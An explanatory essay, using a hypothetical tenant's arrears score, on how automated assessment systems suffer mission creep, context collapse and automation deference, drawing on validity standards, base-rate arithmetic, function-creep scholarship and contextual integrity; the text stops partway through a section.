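# Mission creep, context collapse and automation deference in automated assessment systems

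## What an automated assessment is and why its scope matters

An automated assessment system is software that turns data about a person into a score, rank, category or flag, which somebody then uses in a decision about that person. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes two typical settings. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, the software estimates how likely the defendant is to miss the court date or be arrested again. When a call worker at a child welfare agency decides which reports of abuse warrant investigation, the software estimates the danger to the child.

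In both settings a person makes the decision, and the organisation usually bought or built the system for that one decision. Other people may find the output useful too. But a score that works well for one decision can be useless for another, and a reader can't tell which is the case from the score alone.

### From data to action

Teresa, a hypothetical tenant, rents a flat from a city housing department. The department uses software to look for tenants who are about to fall behind with their rent, so that it can help them early.

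The first step is the data. The department's records hold Teresa's payments, the length of her tenancy and her past calls to the office. They include two late payments this spring, but not the fact that her employer had paid her wages late. The second step is the score. The software compares her record with those of earlier tenants and gives her a score of 71, meaning an estimated 71% chance that she will miss two months' rent within half a year. The third step is the decision. A housing officer reads every file with a score above 60 and must decide whether the tenant needs help. He decides that Teresa does. The fourth step is the action, in this case a phone call and the offer of an appointment with a debt adviser, which she can refuse.

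Each move from one step to the next needs its own justification, even though ordinary speech reduces them all to "the computer flagged her and they rang her up". *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) examines a hiring case in which software predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. An employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, nobody has measured diligence, since people also leave jobs because of working conditions or better offers elsewhere. Nor has anybody shown that rejection is the right response to a short expected stay.

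Their chain runs from data to a claim about the person to a decision. It helps to treat the action as a separate step, because the same decision can lead to actions with very different consequences. A decision that a tenant needs attention might lead to a phone call, an inspection of the flat or a notice to leave. Evidence that is good enough to justify the phone call may be far too weak to justify the notice.

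### Accurate for what?

Suppose a journalist asks the housing department whether its tool is accurate. The question has no answer until somebody names the use.

The people who design school examinations and psychological tests have long worked with this idea. Their common rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. It calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. In one of its examples, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course next year does not show that a school may use the scores to decide who moves up a grade or to judge the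 teacher. Each use rests on different assumptions and needs its own evidence.

The same rulebook divides the work. The developer should state how people are meant to interpret and use the scores, and for which population. Anyone who wants to do something else with them has to justify the new use and, if necessary, collect new evidence. Nor does good evidence settle the matter, because someone still has to weigh the benefits of the use against its harms. (A revision is under way, and AERA and NCME were still asking their members for comments on it at a session of the 2026 AERA meeting.)

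Researchers disagree about whether validity is a feature of the measuring instrument or of how it is interpreted or used. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate machine learning models, distinguishes these two philosophical positions and adopts the second. Coston and colleagues lean toward the first, treating a model as valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure.

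The disagreement probably matters less here than it seems to. One of Coston and colleagues' examples is software meant to predict reoffending that developers trained on re-arrest records. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict re-arrest accurately and crime quite inaccurately. To notice this fault, one has to ask what the judge takes the score to mean, and both accounts lead to that question.

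Evidence of an assessment's accuracy can go out of date even when its use stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. Researchers followed its estimates over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average estimate was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average estimate had risen to 7.6% and actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%. EuroSCORE got no worse at ranking patients by risk, so a hospital that wanted only to pick out its riskier patients would have found little wrong with it. But a surgeon who quoted the percentage to a patient would have badly overstated the danger.

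Calling an assessment "validated" obscures all this. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that people use the term inconsistently and may mistake it for a sign of approval for clinical use.

### Who is in the group

A system that looks for a trait will behave differently in groups where the trait is common than in groups where it is rare. Describing this difference requires three terms.

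A *false positive* is a person whom the system flags but who does not have the trait. Teresa is one if she would have paid her rent on time without help. The *base rate*, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of a population that has the trait. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the trait. The housing officer would most like to know this last figure when a flagged file reaches his desk, because it measures how often such flags are right.

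The base rate is a property of the people assessed, not of the software. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* makes this point about medical tests. The rate can vary a good deal between ordinary institutions doing similar work. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

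When a trait is rare, even an accurate test can flag mostly people who lack it, because they far outnumber the people who have it. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, report an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, in which a rapid Covid-19 test detects 80% of infected people and correctly clears 98% of the uninfected. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, only 2% of the positive results are right, compared with 81.6% for the same test if one person in ten is infected.

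Professionals find this hard, even in their own field. Hefter and colleagues gave eight medical problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants got the answer wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. The study was small and online, and it used written problems rather than real consultations. But earlier research supports the same conclusion, which makes it less safe to assume that a person reading a flag will automatically judge its significance correctly.

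### Limits that are missing, ignored or moved

A *scope limit* is a stated boundary on how a system may be used. It specifies which question the output may be used to answer, which people it may be used to assess, which decisions it may inform, who may use it, and the most serious action it may support. In Teresa's department, a scope limit might allow housing officers to use the score to choose which current tenants to offer help, but not to support any action more serious than that offer.

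The case for defining an assessment's scope follows from the case about validity. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an institution should rely on a claim about a person only as far as the evidence supports it, and should otherwise narrow the use or withdraw the claim. That is harder with general-purpose AI models, which customers adapt to many kinds of tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to monitor the full range of such a model's applications. A developer can hardly write a precise limit for an assessment it does not know about, so the job would fall to the organisation that sets it up.

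Now suppose that Teresa's score turns up in an eviction case. Quite different histories could lie behind this.

Perhaps the contract with the supplier covers only what the software computes, and no document limits what the department may do with the result. In that case, the legal team broke no rule when it asked for access and got it.

Or the department did limit use of the scores to offers of help, but did not enforce the limit. The legal team could open the scores with its passwords all along, and no one checked who was opening them.

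Or suppose the city council heard evidence and voted to let the department use the scores in eviction cases. The council would then have formally widened the limit on their use.

These cases may look identical to Teresa, since she gets the same letter, but they call for different remedies. Where no limit exists, someone has to write one. Redrafting a limit that isn't enforced would achieve nothing, because it needs access controls and somebody with the power to act on breaches. The council's vote at least gives Teresa something to contest, because it has a date, a responsible body and, with luck, reasons.

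The vote counts as a fresh decision only if the council actually weighed the change. Simply approving what the legal team has been doing for a year is close to making no decision at all. The council can permit the new use, but its permission isn't evidence that the score is suitable for it. Researchers tested the score as a guide to offering help, so under the testing profession's rule the department would still have to justify relying on it in an eviction.

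### Three failures

The names for what can go wrong come from separate literatures.

*Mission creep* is the gradual spread of a system to uses beyond its intended purpose, without a new decision that weighs the change. Scholars of technology law call it function creep. Bert-Jaap Koops remarks in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that authors in that field and in surveillance studies typically feel no need to define the term because it is so familiar.

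*Context collapse* means taking an output made for one setting and reading it in another as if it still meant the same thing. The term comes from research on social media, where it describes the merging of audiences that a person would normally keep apart, such as when friends, relatives and an employer all read the same post.

*Automation deference* means accepting a system's output in place of the judgement one was supposed to make, whatever the cause. One cause is automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues define as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

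The failures affect different steps. Mission creep changes the decision or the action. Teresa's score of 71 was meant to help an officer decide whether to offer help, but a lawyer now uses it to decide whether to evict. A real example is COMPAS, a corrections tool that courts came to use in sentencing.

Context collapse changes what the score means. If a private landlord sees Teresa's score of 71, he will probably read it as a general verdict on her as a tenant. But the score is based on a comparison with the city's other tenants, and it estimates what will happen over six months if nobody steps in. The landlord's own tenants may have a different base rate of arrears, and he may be considering a lease that runs for years.

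Deference removes the check between the score and the action. The housing officer's job was to open the file, and perhaps to ask Teresa what had happened in the spring. If he forwards every score above 60 without reading further, the department still formally has a decision step, but nobody finds out about the late wages.

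## Mission creep: how a system acquires uses nobody approved

By the time Teresa's rent score appears in an eviction case, it may be hard to find anyone who decided to use it there. Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep" to criticise a technology, according to *The concept of function creep*, but none before that paper was about the concept itself.

People still use the terms "function creep" and "mission creep" loosely. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing about the Covid-19 pandemic, reports that function creep tends to mean a slow change in what a system does, while mission creep means a project outgrows its aim, especially by outliving a crisis. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps* notes that people also treat the two as synonyms. In assessment systems, both usually happen together anyway.

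### What Koops's definition covers

Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

A system's proper activity is what it ought to do, as opposed to everything it could do. *Function creep*, a page from a 2024 course on digital ethics, gives the example of a hammer, which is for hitting nails even though someone could crush a skull with it. In the same way, someone could use the arrears score to pick out tenants to evict, but that is not its proper activity.

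A change is transformative when it gives the system a different kind of use, such as when a tenant's score starts to determine whether they lose their home. If the city builds another estate and the software scores 400 more tenants, its use stays the same, and Koops calls the change linear. He argues that creep is transformative change that looks linear.

The word "imperceptibly" modifies "transformative", though it is easy to misread. People may see each change, such as a circulated memo, passwords for the legal team or an updated manual, but miss that these changes have turned the system into something different. In a longer abstract of *The concept of function creep*, Koops says that the concern lies partly in the change itself and partly in people's failure to acknowledge that it needs discussion.

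Calling the new use "contestable" is milder than calling it "wrong". The use may turn out to be a good idea, but people can fairly object that nobody debated it first.

### Other kinds of growth

Feature creep, where developers keep adding functions to a product, is one of several things that resemble mission creep but are not the same problem. The entry on *creeping featurism* in a dictionary of programmers' slang describes it as a design fault, because the extras destroy whatever elegance the product had. If the arrears software gains a calendar and a chat window, the housing officers may find it annoying, but Teresa is no worse off.

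Project managers face a similar problem, scope creep. *Scope Creep* describes it as the growth of a project past its original boundaries through additions that each seem reasonable. The steps look small in both cases, but scope creep usually harms the budget or delivery date, and it can happen before the software has scored any tenants.

An openly approved extension is harder to classify. Several US states passed laws that gave police access to databases that began as a healthcare tool for prescribers. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* calls this function creep, but under Koops's definition the term applies only if the lawmakers failed to see, or to say, how much they were changing.

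The same test separates creep from ordinary innovation, in which an inventor who finds a new use for an old system usually announces it. If the housing department had published a plan to predict evictions, invited comments and tested the score for that purpose, Koops would have no reason to call the result creep, even if the software were the same.

### What can change

The purpose of a system is the obvious thing to watch, but a system can drift in other ways too. In Teresa's department they might look like this:

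- Purpose: the department uses the arrears score to decide whose kitchen to renovate first.
- Population: it scores people on the waiting list, who have never paid it any rent.
- Data: the supplier adds electricity use to the payment records.
- User: the council's benefits office gets a login.
- Severity of consequence: a score above 60, which used to lead to a phone call, now leads to an inspection of the flat.

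Using the score in an eviction case changes the purpose, the user and the severity of the consequences all at once, so somebody might notice. A change in the population or the data is probably easier to miss, because the officer still sees the same screen and makes a decision with the same name. But the evidence that the score works comes from other people or other inputs.

Protections can also weaken while a system's purpose stays the same. Markus Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A 2007 Swedish law allowed the Security Service to monitor someone preventively if there were particular reasons to assume they would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation found that the service had trouble meeting this requirement. In 2015 a looser test of "significant risk" replaced it, with an even looser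 test for people connected to an organisation that posed such a risk. Naarttijärvi thinks changes like this attract less public attention because they are technical. The housing department could do something similar by lowering its cut-off from 60 to 50, or by dropping the rule that an officer reads the file.

### Why it happens

Once a system exists, adding another use costs very little. When the housing department bought its software, it had to find the money, run a tender and tell the council what the software was for. Giving the legal team a login takes an afternoon. The expense of the original purchase forced somebody to ask permission, but the new use brings no expense that would force anyone to ask again. Mission creep also happens outside software. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* notes that the driving licence began as a road safety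 measure and gradually became a general proof of identity.

Having a tool also affects what people want to do. In a 1977 book excerpted by Mars Hill Audio, Langdon Winner called this reverse adaptation: people adjust their ends to suit their technical means. A department with a score for every tenant will start to notice decisions the scores could inform. This need not involve any mysterious momentum in the technology. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen contrast that idea with the work of Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute creep to users' creativity.

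Each step then looks small beside the one before it. Naarttijärvi gives an unusually well-documented example. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of a handful of foreigners, usually no more than three a year, whom it wanted to deport as suspected members of terrorist organisations but could not safely send back. Legislators said this was a serious departure from normal legal protections, acceptable only for so narrow a group. After prime minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986, a committee considered extending the law to other people and called further exceptions "out of the question".

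In 2007 the government extended preventive surveillance after all, citing the old law as a precedent. In 2012 another law let law enforcement agencies access records of past calls and phone locations without any particular level of suspicion, and let them authorise the access themselves. Over the years legislators kept reusing the same assessment of how far such records invade privacy, almost word for word, although the records had changed from numbers dialled on a landline to the movements of a mobile phone.

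These are surveillance powers rather than scoring tools, so they show how the steps can add up but not how often this happens with assessments. Legislators also approved each of these laws, which complicates the picture of creep as something nobody approves. They compared each proposal with the previous law, when they should have compared it with where they started.

Budgets can push in the same direction. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, traced six American welfare systems through official documents, court records, journalism and independent evaluations. He argues that an agency can count the money it recovers and the violations it detects within a budget year, but it is much harder to show that it prevented a crisis. New York's labour department publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud" from its unemployment insurance system.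 When the State Comptroller's auditors asked for the basis of the figure, the department couldn't document it and refused them the data they needed to check it. The figure is therefore unreliable as a measure of fraud, though the department evidently thought it worth advertising.

Vendors also have a motive, since a supplier that charges per user or per module earns more from a tool with more uses. Dedyaev's six cases support this less than one might expect, because of the two unemployment systems that moved furthest toward policing claimants, Michigan's came from an outside contractor and New York's was in-house. But six cases are too few to rule out vendor influence. He was also studying whether systems shift from helping people to controlling them, which he distinguishes from function creep, and a vendor might well add uses without affecting that balance.

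Emergencies get systems approved quickly, and the approval outlasts the emergency. The New York tool began as a crisis measure in 2020 and became part of a four-year modernisation plan. The department later extended it to a neighbouring programme, the Excluded Workers Fund. It is hard to say how typical this is, because the 30 publications in the pandemic review that raised the danger of creep discussed it largely speculatively and relied on older precedents, such as the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dedyaev thinks a crisis speeds up the drift without causing it. His evidence is shaky, because one of his comparisons treats Michigan's system, MiDAS, as a product of the pandemic, although his own chronology has it starting in 2013.

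Finally, a system is harder to withdraw than to adopt. MiDAS wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. By Dedyaev's account, it took one administrative decision to start this and nine years to reverse it, including a legal settlement and new legislation in 2017, a state Supreme Court ruling in 2022 and a $20 million compensation settlement in 2024. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because his table dates the automated fraud findings to 2013–2015, and much of the nine years therefore went to remedying the harm afterwards. Michigan launched MiDAS to detect fraud, so this was not a new use, but the case shows how hard it is to undo a harmful use, whether new or original.

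Mission creep is not inevitable. Los Angeles County built a similar predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness, in a field under heavy financial and political pressure. Dedyaev tracked six features over four years and found no movement toward control on any of them, though he did all the coding alone and marks some of the Los Angeles results as preliminary. A plausible explanation is that the county's system has no penalty to impose, so its mistakes mostly lead to people getting help they didn't need. A legal team has much less use for a list that can only trigger offers of help, unless somebody gives the team that list for another purpose.

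### Why a new use needs its own decision

Suppose the score predicts evictions quite well and the legal team uses it sensibly. One can still argue that something is wrong, roughly as follows.

1. An organisation needs a justification for using an assessment that can seriously affect people.
2. The decision that approved the system justified one use, by weighing its benefits against its harms.
3. The new use has different benefits and harms.
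4. Nobody has weighed them.
5. So the organisation has not justified the new use.

The third premise explains why Koops insists on transformative change. It is false of the 400 extra tenants, if they resemble the others, because an unnecessary phone call wastes only ten minutes of Teresa's time. It is true of the evictions, because a mistaken eviction would take away her home.

Most real disputes will probably be about the fourth premise, because organisations can usually produce some document, and Sweden had entire statutes. Whether those statutes satisfy the argument depends on what the legislators examined, and a privacy assessment copied from the landline era is poor evidence that they examined much.

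The second premise depends on the original decision being good. If the council approved the arrears score after a ten-minute sales presentation, the first use lacks a justification too, and limiting the score to that use would not help.

This conclusion leaves open whether the eviction use is harmful or whether the department could justify it if it tried. But because nobody proposed using the score in evictions, Teresa and the other tenants lost the chance to object before the letters went out.

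### Is reuse a bad thing?

People often reuse systems to good effect. Phone companies keep call records for their own purposes, and researchers in sub-Saharan Africa use them to study how people move, which helps with public health. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* calls this a form of function creep. A strict rule against new uses would have prohibited this research.

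This is a good objection to such a rule, but the argument above requires only that somebody weigh the new use. Even that takes time, and during an epidemic a delay can be worse than a hasty decision. So the effort should depend on what could go wrong, and a department that wants to use its score for ordering leaflets doesn't need to hold a hearing.

One beneficial reuse does not guarantee that the next will be beneficial. The same paper reports a worry that phone data used for humanitarian work will later be used to predict and prevent unwanted migration. It describes a common pattern in which a technology first used to care for people is later used to control them.

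### Kornweitz's objection

Arif Kornweitz, who studies the conflicts between AI ethics and humanitarian ethics, makes a deeper criticism in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. A company that uses a system to control access to its grounds can also use it to track attendance or check whether workers are wearing masks. In his view, this flexibility is a core feature, and calling its results "creep" presents the normal case as an exception. The word also suggests that somebody controlled the system at first and then lost control.

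He adds that anyone who says a system has strayed from its purpose must first accept someone's account of that purpose, usually that of someone powerful.

Kornweitz's first example is the United Nations World Food Programme, which distributes food aid and keeps biometric data about recipients in a database called SCOPE. The programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might retaliate against them if it came to believe they were supplying data to American agencies. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. Kornweitz argues that the mere possibility of a new use put people at risk, even though the system's processing had not changed.

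The example shows a gap in Koops's definition, which requires a change in what the system does. Here, the set of organisations around the data changed, and the aid workers were afraid of who might become a user. It is less clear that the example shows creep to be normal. A review of the software alone would have missed the change, but one that also covered new partners could have caught it.

The second example is an audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that scored patients' health risk. The algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Less money is spent on Black patients' care, so they received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The algorithm did not use race as a variable, so the researchers had to add it to their analysis. Kornweitz describes the audit as a deliberate use of function creep that exposed the norms built into the system by giving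 it a purpose its makers never intended.

That seems to stretch the term. The researchers published what they had done, so it wasn't imperceptible, and they were examining the score, not using it to decide anyone's treatment. But the case shows that restricting a system to its intended purpose doesn't necessarily make it safe, because the score was unfair to Black patients in the job its makers had designed it for.

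Koops could accept the claim that repurposing is normal. He doesn't define creep as rare, and a routine practice can still need a justification. Kornweitz's criticism applies to people who expect a well-designed system to be used only for its original purpose.

### How far regular review answers him

According to Kornweitz, Koops recommends that those responsible for a system regularly assess how it is working and discuss the effects of possible creep. If creep has occurred, they should explain why the change fits what the system ought to do and, where necessary, take steps to make it more acceptable.

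This copes well with the idea that repurposing is normal. Nobody schedules regular reviews for an event they consider exceptional. It also avoids a difficulty that Kornweitz finds in a proposal to build the limits into police software, so that it pauses when a use looks incompatible and waits for a human to clear it. A pause can itself hurt people, for instance if they need the system to process their data before they can get documents. (Legal limits on the purposes for which organisations may use personal data raise problems of their own.)

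The remedy does much less about power. If the housing department reviews its own use of the score, the officials who wanted the eviction list will argue that it fits the score's purpose, which they can describe as "managing arrears", a phrase that covers almost anything. The course page on function creep suggests an independent evaluator, public deliberation and a risk assessment as thorough as the original one. Those would help, but the evaluator also needs authority. New York's Comptroller was independent and produced strong findings about the fraud system. Dedyaev reports that the audit could not be enforced, that a related bill passed the Assembly but never got a vote in the Senate, and that the system carried on as before.

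So Koops's answer to Kornweitz works only if the reviewers can stop a use and the people the system assesses have a say in what counts as its purpose. The review would also have to re-examine the original use from time to time, since that is where Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault.

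## Context collapse: when a score keeps its number and loses its meaning

A reviewer who looks only for new uses of a score can miss a change in what the score means. The software may produce the same numbers as before, and officers may use them for the same purpose, but a 71 no longer means what it did. Context collapse is one name for this, though the term was coined to describe people and their audiences and only partly fits scores.

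### Where the term comes from

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) that people behave like actors, adjusting their performance to whoever is watching. An office worker is careful in a meeting and franker over drinks afterwards. This works only if the people at the meeting aren't also at the bar. Goffman called keeping audiences apart "audience segregation".

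In *No Sense of Place* (1985), Joshua Meyrowitz applied the idea to radio and television, which he thought had removed the barriers between social situations. Marwick and boyd retell one of his examples in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* (2010). Stokely Carmichael, a Black Power advocate, spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. On broadcast television he had to choose one, and he used the style he used with black audiences, which engaged them and alienated white viewers.

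danah boyd carried the idea over to social media, writing of "collapsed contexts" in a 2002 thesis. Nobody seems quite sure who first turned the phrase round. By the time of their joint paper, Marwick and boyd were using "context collapse" for the way Twitter flattens several audiences into one. They asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and got 226 responses from 181 people. Many coped by leaving things out. One would not post anything that a mother, employer or professor shouldn't see. The researchers wanted a range of views rather than a representative sample, so the answers show how people cope but not how many do so.

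The Society Pages' *Context Collapse* (2013), a review of this literature, adds that users often act as if their audience were limited, although anyone could be reading.

### What carries over to scores

Like a social media post, a score can be made for one audience and reach another without looking any different. The new readers then fill in the missing background from their own setting.

But Teresa, the hypothetical tenant with the arrears score, has less control over what others see than a Twitter user does. She didn't write her score and may not know that it exists. She can't hold something back because a landlord might be reading, or show the housing officer one score and everyone else another.

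The harm is usually different too. An employer who comes across a photo of his employee drunk at a party understands what he is looking at, and the harm comes from his seeing it at all. A score does harm when the reader misunderstands it. Teresa might not mind a landlord seeing her 71 if he knew what it meant.

A score's context can also collapse without its audiences merging. Carmichael had difficulty because everyone was watching at once, but a score can pass from one office to another over several years, and a single reader is enough to cause the collapse.

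Context collapse in an assessment system requires three things: the output's meaning depends on some condition of the setting it was made for, someone reads the output where that condition doesn't hold, and the reader acts as if it did. A landlord who knows that the score covers only six months, and treats it accordingly, is using it outside its original setting without context collapse.

### Contextual integrity

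Privacy scholars have a theory with a similar name, contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tied privacy to the norms of particular social contexts, such as medicine or the workplace. Some norms determine what information is appropriate to gather in a context, and others govern how people may distribute it. Breaching either kind violates contextual integrity, as Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*.

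This theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy (Nissenbaum, 2019, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*). One of Nissenbaum's examples of an appropriate flow is a tenant giving her landlord details of her finances. To judge a flow, one has to specify the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the constraints under which the information moves.

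If the housing department sends Teresa's score to a private landlord, the subject is still Teresa, and the recipient is still a landlord, as in Nissenbaum's example. But the sender is now the department, the information is a prediction rather than a payslip, and Teresa did not choose to share it. Someone who defends the transfer because landlords always ask about money has compared only the subject and the recipient, two of the five parameters.

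The score also raises a question central to Nissenbaum's later paper. When analysts infer new data from old data, it isn't obvious that the norms for the old data are sufficient for the new. Even if Teresa accepts that her landlord knows when she paid her rent, it doesn't follow that it's acceptable for him to have a forecast of when she will stop paying.

Context collapse and violations of contextual integrity can each occur without the other. A landlord who bribes a clerk for Teresa's score and then interprets it carefully has violated her privacy without misreading anything. If the department let tenants download their own scores, Teresa might properly give hers to a landlord, and he could still misread it.

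The theory has become popular. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticises it, mentions a review that found no dissenters among scientists discussing the theory, though their grasp of it varied. Some philosophers object that "context" is vague and that the theory favours existing customs. The second objection matters here because if council offices have swapped scores for ten years, the swapping may have come to look like a norm. Nissenbaum does require norms to be legitimate, and she says that a context's purposes and values define it. A critic of the swapping can therefore appeal to those purposes and values instead of custom, although Nissenbaum admits that people often disagree about the purposes.

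### The portability trap and transfer context bias

The computer science literature is more concerned with moving the tool than with moving information about a person. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a "portability trap". People fall into it when they fail to see that an algorithm designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. (The second author is the same danah boyd.)

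They blame the training of programmers, who learn to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages this by grouping problems by the kind of task. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee can all count as "classification", so one method appears to suit all three. Each problem arrives as a table of data, without the context of the courtroom or bank it came from.

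Selbst and colleagues cite an older case from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had thought about different electrical sockets but not about how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Selbst and colleagues add that even two court districts can differ enough in their local concerns about fairness that a system made for one doesn't suit the other.

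Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, describe the same problem as a form of "bias", which they use neutrally to mean any deviation from a standard. *Transfer context bias* can result when someone uses an algorithm outside its intended contexts. A simple example is a self-driving car built for American roads but used in Britain, where people drive on the left. A subtler example is a research hospital's algorithm used in a rural clinic. The clinic's patients are probably different, so the algorithm's estimates will be off. If the algorithm is based on the hospital's level of resources, it may also allocate care in a way that is morally wrong for the clinic.

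Whether a failure counts as transfer context bias depends on what use the makers intended, so it is hard to know whom to blame if they never stated it. If the company had meant its car for the whole world, Danks and London would blame the same crash on the training data. The company would then be responsible for collecting the wrong data, rather than the buyer for taking the car abroad.

Both ideas mostly concern software that is moved to a new context. Context collapse includes that case, but also the case where the software stays in the housing department and only the 71 is used elsewhere. Danks and London have a separate category, *interpretation bias*, for a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. This mismatch can arise even in the intended context. Context collapse as used here overlaps with both of their categories.

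### When the base rate changes

Suppose the city's tool catches 80% of the tenants who are about to fall behind and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A housing association for retired civil servants, whose pensions arrive on time, buys the same tool. These invented figures show what happens to 1,000 tenants in each place.

| | City | Housing association |
|---|---|---|
| About to fall behind | 200 | 10 |
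| Rightly flagged | 160 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| All flagged | 240 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 7% |

The tool tells the two kinds of tenant apart equally well in both places. It flags 80% of tenants who are about to fall behind and only 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies by eight the odds that a tenant is about to fall behind. In the city, those odds start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4, and a flag raises them to 2 to 1. At the association, they start at 10 to 990, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 12.

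In general, if *s* is the share of true cases the tool catches, *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags and *b* the base rate, then the positive predictive value is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With these error rates, half of all flags are correct when the base rate is one in nine (about 11%), and most are wrong when it is lower.

In the city, the tool leaves 760 tenants unflagged, and 40 of them, about 5%, will fall behind. That is close to the 7% of flagged tenants who will fall behind at the association. An officer who moved from the city to the association would have to treat a flagged tenant much as he used to treat an unflagged one.

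Reading the score as a percentage doesn't avoid this problem, because the city's base rate is built into it. If the evidence behind a score of 71 is equally strong at the association, replacing the city's starting odds of 1 to 4 with the association's odds of 1 to 99 lowers the probability to about 9%, although the screen still shows 71.

These calculations may understate the tool's errors, because they assume that its error rates stay the same in the new setting. A retired civil servant, for example, might pay late because of a stay in hospital rather than a shortage of money. The tool would then be using the wrong signs as well as the wrong starting odds.

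### When the trait stands for something else

Scores often predict something easy to record instead of what people want to know, such as arrests instead of offences, or the cost of care instead of the need for it. Whether this matters depends on who is reading the score.

Suppose a health insurer has software that forecasts what each patient will cost next year. The finance department uses the forecast to decide how much money to set aside, and cost is the right thing to predict for that purpose. A clinic then uses the same forecast to decide which patients most need a nurse to visit them. The forecast may be equally accurate in both offices, but the clinic is using cost to measure need, and cost is a poor measure of need for anyone who is ill but has received little care.

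Similarly, a police chief can use a forecast of arrests to decide how many cells to staff, but a judge assessing how dangerous a defendant is needs a forecast of offences. Arrest records are a distorted measure of offences, as the earlier example of re-arrest data showed.

Selbst and colleagues raise the possibility that a defendant's "failure to appear" in court is in practice a proxy for poverty. Someone may miss a hearing because they couldn't afford the journey. This matters little if a court uses the score to decide whom to send a reminder and a bus ticket, because it can help people attend whatever the reason they might be absent. But a court that reads the score as a measure of willingness to flee could jail people because they are too poor to travel.

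A landlord who reads Teresa's 71 as a measure of how responsible she is makes the same kind of mistake.

### When the caveats fall away

The supplier's manual might spell out the conditions on Teresa's 71, such as the six-month limit and the assumption that nobody helps her.

The housing officer can see these conditions on his screen by clicking a help button. When he exports the list, the spreadsheet has a column headed "risk" but leaves out the conditions. A colleague summarises the spreadsheet in an email about "our high-risk tenants", and a benefits officer copies that phrase into Teresa's file. Somebody finds it there two years later, without the score or the conditions.

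Each person told the truth but left out what the next reader didn't seem to need. An offer of help in the first month should have changed the forecast, but the person with the file can't tell whether anyone made one.

Marwick and boyd noticed a simple version of this on Twitter, where people often altered messages when reposting them and could remove any reference to the original. Danks and London point to a deeper difficulty: developers can rarely specify exactly what their system's output means in every context. They imagine a monitoring system that calculates a "surveillance value" for each individual. The value could express uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that he is doing something suspicious now, or his similarity to past wrongdoers in a large database. An agency that receives the value without an explanation might treat a man whose identity is merely uncertain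 as a likely criminal. Neither paper tracks a score from office to office, so they make the mechanism plausible without showing how common it is.

Reassuring claims about a tool can also be repeated without the conditions they depend on. Selbst and colleagues describe a risk tool whose makers guarantee that, at certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in the treatment of defendants will stay below a given percentage. The guarantee holds only if judges follow the recommendations. A judge who follows them some of the time is in effect using different cut-offs, and if a judge departs from them more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may not hold at all. Selbst and colleagues also worry that if code is labelled "fair", other people will reuse it without noticing the conditions behind the label.

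### Collapse without creep, and creep without collapse

Context collapse often accompanies mission creep, since a new use tends to bring new readers. But each can happen alone.

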